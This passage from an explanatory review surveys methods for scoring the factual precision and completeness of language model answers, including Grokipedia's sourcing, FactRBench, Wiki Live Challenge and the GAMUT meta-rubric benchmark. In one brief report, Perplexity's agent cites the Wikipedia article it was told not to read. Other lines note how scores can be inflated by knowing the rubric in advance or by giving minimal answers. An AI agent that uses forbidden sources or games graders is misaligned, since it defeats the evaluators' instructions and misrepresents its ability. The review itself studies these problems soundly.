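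They then gave three models conflicting documents on 100 contested questions and asked for short reports. About half the claims in the reports contradicted at least one document and were supported by another. Telling the models to hedge hardly helped. Under the most detailed instructions, CS-C fell from 0.513 to 0.502 for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 0.539 to 0.558 for Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may partly be a fault of the measure. A careful report might explain that one source favours a practice and another opposes it, but splitting that sentence produces two one-sided claims, each of which can count as a conflict.

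Showing a model the detected conflicts worked somewhat better. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 84.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly with search results alone. Its accuracy rose to 86.8% with a prompt to weigh the evidence carefully, and to 89.0% when it could revise its answers after seeing the conflicts. For the other three models, accuracy with revision was about one percentage point higher than with the prompt to weigh evidence carefully.

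Counting all documents equally gives a widely repeated mistake more weight than a single accurate source. For example, when asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal, then switched to the wrong answer because several documents described chewing it as illegal. In a small trial, the researchers had a model rate the documents' trustworthiness first, but this raised one model's accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

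### Grokipedia and the choice of sources

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. Within days, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected almost all of its 885,000 articles for *What did Elon change?* and compared their citations with those of the matching Wikipedia articles. For the comparison, they used the reliability ratings that Wikipedia's editors maintain for 880 websites. About 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia.

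| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles cited neither. It also linked to about a thousand conversations with Grok. The article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cited a conversation in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt". If a grader used Grokipedia to check Grok's answers, it could accept a claim because Grok had made it before.

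Ratings by Wikipedia's editors tend to favour Wikipedia, and Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is owned by the organisation behind Wikipedia. But a separate set of ratings, based on expert assessments of news sites, gave a similar result. Sites in its upper range received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Neither set covers most of the citations, and a poor source can still be right about a given fact, so these figures don't measure accuracy. They also describe Grokipedia at launch. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) still found many errors a year later, but thought Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia's ability to find obscure details.

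Entailment works the same way whichever encyclopedia serves as y*. Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's, so they probably support more claims, and a model might well get a higher precision score with the less reliable reference. Because the score wouldn't show this, whoever runs the test has to decide which sources to trust before checking what they entail, using evidence such as their citations, their record of errors and how they make corrections.

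### Facts that change and questions that divide experts

Sources can also disagree without any of them being wrong. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) distinguishes direct conflicts from changes over time and differences in detail. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar classification for web searches. Its data are 458 queries that experts sorted by why the sources disagree, and each reason calls for a different response.

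| What the search results show | Queries | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Give the answer |
| Several answers that can all be right | 115 | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Present the views neutrally |
| Some outdated pages | 62 | Prefer the latest information |
| Some false pages | 5 | Ignore the unreliable pages |

Only five of the 297 disagreements came from false pages, so a grader shouldn't treat every conflict as an error. This share doesn't describe the web in general, because the queries came from collections built around particular kinds of disagreement.

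Models often fail to tell these cases apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right category for 70.0% of the test queries, and 11 decision models scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the decision models' choices, although dates should help distinguish an outdated page from a false one.

Adding a date to a claim removes many conflicts caused by change. ConflictBench includes a question about the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, with passages that give figures from different years. Stating one figure as the current population contradicts at least one passage, but giving the figure's year can avoid this. If an answer uses the present tense, the grader has to decide which date it refers to, and the reference has to cover that date.

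On questions that divide experts, a reference can also avoid contradicting itself by naming who holds each view. If two historians give different causes for a war, they can't both be right, but a reference can consistently entail that each of them holds their own view. The attributable-to-identified-sources standard already has this form. Automatic checkers can still confuse beliefs with facts. Semnani and colleagues found that CLAIRE sometimes treated two people's differing beliefs as a factual contradiction.

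Attribution makes an answer safer but less informative, because readers learn who believes something and not whether it is true. Attribution also works for any view, however poorly founded. A reference that includes Stormfront entails many true statements about what people on Stormfront believe, and an answer could present these beside historians' views without making an unsupported claim. Deciding which views belong in the answer requires a judgement about expertise that entailment can't provide.

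## GAMUT and the measurement of complete answers

Checking whether a reference entails an answer doesn't determine what the answer should include. It also favours answers with few claims, because deleting claims can never turn a pass into a failure. For example, a biography that says only that George Harrison was a musician passes whenever a fuller biography containing that claim passes.

To measure what an answer leaves out, evaluators reverse the relation. Precision requires the reference to entail each claim in the answer. *Recall*, the share of required facts that the answer contains, requires the answer y to entail each required fact f:

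y ⇒ f

"Harrison died on 29 November 2001" covers the required fact that he died in 2001, but "Harrison died in 2001" doesn't cover a required fact that gives the full date, so vagueness now lowers the score. The reversed test has the opposite weakness. Adding text can never lose a fact that the answer already covered, so recall favours saying as much as possible. Under strict entailment, an answer that contradicts itself covers every fact, because a contradiction entails every statement.

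Theories of questions also distinguish answering a question from saying something true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example of someone who asks who was President of the USA in 1978 and is told that it was someone over three inches tall. This is true, but most theorists wouldn't count it as an answer. In *inquisitive semantics*, a theory the entry describes, an answer is whatever resolves the question, so any statement that entails an answer is also an answer. Entailment runs in the same direction in recall.

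### Deciding what an answer must contain

To measure recall, evaluators must also decide which facts in the reference a good answer must contain. Researchers who evaluate summaries and search systems call these required facts *nuggets*. In the traditional method, which *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) automates, an assessor marks some nuggets as "vital" and others as "okay". *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) adds an "avoid" category for wrong or off-topic information.

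*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) leaves the choice to the assessor and accepts that nuggets are "opinions instead of facts". In its worked example, a reporter asks when "Avatar" and "Avengers: Endgame" each held the record for highest-grossing film, and how the studios drew audiences back. The assessor wrote five nuggets. A generated report scored 1.0 on precision but 0.6 on recall, because it omitted when "Avatar" first took the record and when it regained it.

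Scores can depend heavily on the list. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) simulated a system that had the assessors' nuggets in advance, and its recall rose by 44% to 59%. The researchers don't regard this as a real improvement in the reports.

### Required facts from other answers

One way to build the list is to collect facts from existing answers. Liu and colleagues did this for FactRBench, which has 1,096 prompts. For the 649 prompts from FactBench, they had four models write answers and kept the facts that web searches supported. For the 447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, they took the facts from popular human answers.

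A required fact must include the conditions under which it holds. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but the original answer was describing a world without demand for gold jewellery. When people restored missing context to facts like this one, a quarter of the verdicts changed, and many more facts were found to be contradicted. VeriFact, the extraction method behind FactRBench, therefore uses three models to check for missing conditions and relations before it rewrites the facts.

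The table shows results for seven of the 12 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Precision, all prompts | Recall, FactBench | Recall, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.0% | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% | 69.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.5% | 68.4% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 123B | 82.2% | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.8% | 62.8% | 16.9% |
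| Mistral 24B | 80.3% | 61.5% | 17.5% |

FactBench's required facts came from the answers of four models. Those same models have the highest recall on it, and Liu and colleagues warn that their scores may be inflated. On the Reddit questions, where people supplied the facts, GPT-4o dropped from first place to fifth.

An answer can also gain recall from facts that don't address the question. When asked why English isn't the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B confirmed that it isn't but gave no reason. The answer had 100% precision and still got 34% recall, presumably for background facts.

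Liu and colleagues left out questions with many legitimate answers, such as one asking for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, because nobody could compile a complete list of facts for them.

### Required facts from search results

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the list from retrieved documents and weight each fact by importance:

1. A search program retrieves documents for the question from Wikipedia or Google.
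2. A language model extracts short facts from them, and clustering removes duplicates.
3. A judging model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for *salience*, meaning how central the fact is to the topic.
4. The system ranks the facts by importance and keeps either a fixed number or those above a threshold.

With the two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the importance of a fact is

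imp(f) = α × relevance + β × salience

where α and β set the balance between them. The score is then

weighted recall = (total importance of the covered facts) ÷ (total importance of all required facts)

Suppose the list for Harrison has three facts and α = β = 1. His role in the Beatles gets 5 for both ratings, so its importance is 1 + 1 = 2. His year of death gets two 4s, for an importance of 1.5, and the month of his first solo album gets a 3 and a 2, for 0.75. An answer that omits only the month has a plain recall of 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, and a weighted recall of 3.5 ÷ 4.25, or 82%.

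The judge counts a fact as covered only if a careful reader who saw nothing but the answer would be confident the fact is true. This criterion restates the reversed entailment test in plain language.

In tests, six models covered the most important facts more reliably than the full lists. Jafari and colleagues also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. Their unweighted results support this for biographies, where Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led with a precision of 14.1% and a recall of 10.9%. On LongFact, however, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The low precision on biographies is probably due more to limited evidence than to false claims, since the retrieved pages yielded only about 11 facts per person while the models made roughly 30 claims.

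### A Wikipedia article as the list

Another option is to let an encyclopedia's editors choose the facts. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 recent Wikipedia "Good Articles", which have passed a review by other editors. The review requires an article to cover the main aspects of its topic without unnecessary detail. Deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports, wrote articles on the same topics. A model then extracted the facts from each Wikipedia article and checked how many the agent's article confirmed.

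The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, covered 30.8% of the facts. An agent built on GPT-5 covered 21.0%, although it ranked second of 11 in writing quality. In the article on parasitic ants, every system covered the general definitions, but none gave precise figures such as gene counts.

Coverage doesn't distinguish errors from omissions, because a fact scores zero whether the agent's article contradicts it or omits it. Wang and colleagues therefore report conflicts separately. Between 7.6% and 24.7% of the systems' statements contradicted the Wikipedia article.

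The researchers told the agents not to read Wikipedia, but a third of Perplexity's statements cited the Wikipedia article it was supposed to match. The researchers removed such statements before measuring coverage.

Coverage of 31% doesn't mean that readers would miss 69% of what they need, because a gene count has the same weight as a definition, and a second human editor might also have left the count out. Measuring coverage between two independently written human articles on the same topic would show how much of the shortfall is just a different choice of detail.

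### GAMUT's two levels

All these lists consist of separate facts, each of which an answer either covers or doesn't. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* that such lists misrepresent what many questions require. When someone asks which traditional dishes use an ingredient, a good answer names enough of them, but no single dish is required. When someone asks how an everyday object reached its modern form, giving the right milestones in the wrong order is an error.

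The GAMUT benchmark has 1,813 questions that a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, such as how a pastry gets its flaky layers. For each question, a *meta-rubric* describes how the content of a good answer fits together. Fixed rules then turn the meta-rubric into yes-or-no checks, because judging models are more consistent when each decision is narrow.

| Part of the meta-rubric | What a good answer needs | Resulting checks |
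|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | One fact | One check |
| Strict list | Every item | One check per item |
| Flexible list | Enough items, none in particular | A minimum number, plus credit for more |
| Process | Steps in the right order | One check per step, plus checks on the order |
| Relationship | How two things are connected | Checks on the related thing and on each aspect of the connection |

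Every check belongs to one of three tiers: answer-critical, valuable or context. The judge decides whether the answer meets a check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. With M, P, S and C as the numbers of these verdicts, the score for a tier is

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

and the tiers count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total. An answer that meets six of ten checks and misses four scores 0.60. If it gets one of those four wrong instead of leaving it out, the score drops to 4/11, or 0.36.

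### How the rubrics were made and checked

Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question on the web, drafted the meta-rubric and the checks, then verified its sources and searched again for gaps. A small trained team revised the checks in two rounds, and the model made another pass between them. The finished rubrics average 15.2 checks, 94% of which cite a passage from the web.

Chen and colleagues say that a plain checklist would be wrong for 98% of the questions, but that figure includes questions whose only structure is a strict list, which a plain checklist handles well. The 86% of questions with a flexible list are better evidence for their argument.

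The GAMUT paper tested 14 models. The table shows scores for eight of them, with Gemini 3.1 Pro judging the answers. The last column gives scores on a text-only version, where the question names the object.

| Model | GAMUT score | Checks missed | Checks contradicted | Text-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9% | 28.5% | 4.5% | 70.8% |
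| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 68.3% | 8.3% | 17.7% |

Every model omitted information far more often than it contradicted the reference. Claude Opus 4.8 missed more checks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored higher, partly because it contradicted fewer than half as many checks as Gemini did.

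When Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers instead of Gemini, it ranked all 14 models in the same order, with scores within two points of Gemini's. This is good evidence that Gemini didn't favour its own answers when grading. However, Gemini may still have had an advantage because it wrote the first draft of the rubrics, and a model may tend to mention the same facts in its answers that it put in the rubrics. Having a different model draft some of the rubrics would test for this. FactRBench has a similar problem.

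### Any five of thirty dishes

Suppose that 30 dishes use an ingredient and that naming any five is enough. If D is the set of valid dishes and f_d is the fact that dish d uses the ingredient, the rule is

(number of dishes d in D for which y ⇒ f_d) ≥ 5

There are 142,506 ways to choose five dishes from 30, and all of them pass. A checklist of the five best-known dishes would give some of these answers full marks and others zero.

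One answer names five dishes, all valid. Another names 20, of which 15 are valid and five are invented. For the GAMUT score, assume that the rubric contains only one answer-critical check, for naming five dishes, and three valuable checks, for naming 10, 20 and all 30.

| | Five dishes, all valid | Twenty dishes, fifteen valid |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 75% |
| Plain recall | 17% | 50% |
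| Any five of the thirty | Pass | Pass |
| GAMUT score | 67% | 78% |

Precision favours the short answer, though it would also give 100% to an answer with one dish. Plain recall favours the long answer and gives the short one a very low score for doing what was asked. The five-of-thirty rule treats both as sufficient. (F1@K with K = 5 also has a minimum of five, but it would accept any five supported claims, whether or not they named a dish.)

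GAMUT gives extra credit for the additional valid dishes and takes nothing off for the invented ones, because a dish that isn't on the rubric's list doesn't affect the score. For the same reason, a valid dish missing from the list gets no credit. The score should therefore appear beside a precision score, which would penalize the invented dishes.

Rules of this kind have precedents. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a competition in writing reports from retrieved documents, in which a report gets full credit for a nugget if it contains any one of that nugget's accepted answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a question that is settled once any one of three statements is established. Inquisitive semantics can represent such a question, but theories that assign each question a single exhaustive answer can't.

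### Factuality or usefulness

Whether a rubric like GAMUT's still measures factuality is debatable. Chen and colleagues call what it measures "factual completeness", and Jafari and colleagues treat recall as a dimension of factuality. The argument for calling it factuality is that the checks concern facts backed by evidence, and that leaving facts out can mislead, as when an answer reports a stadium's approval but not the court ruling that blocked it.

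The opposing view is that the checks are factual but the choice of checks isn't. For example, nothing in a cookbook entails that five dishes are enough. Two assessors could agree on every fact about the ingredient but disagree about whether an answer passes, because one requires three dishes and the other eight. GAMUT instructs its judge to assess whether an answer would be "genuinely useful and accurate", whereas FACTS Grounding judges the two qualities separately, with an initial screening step that *Thomson* (2026) describes as preventing gaming by minimal answers.

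The second view seems more accurate for the dishes, because naming five of them gives readers a false belief only if the answer implies that there are no others. "Only these five dishes use it" is false, and a precision test should catch it. But if someone asks for every dish that uses the ingredient, readers may take a list of five as complete even without the word "only", and the omission is then a factual problem. A grader can handle both cases by checking whether the answer implies that it is complete and scoring its coverage separately.

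Evaluators also need a way to check the coverage scores. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out that existing benchmarks lack answers whose completeness is known. Evaluators could create such answers by deleting chosen facts from a complete answer, then check whether the score falls by the right amount, but someone would still have to decide what made the original complete.
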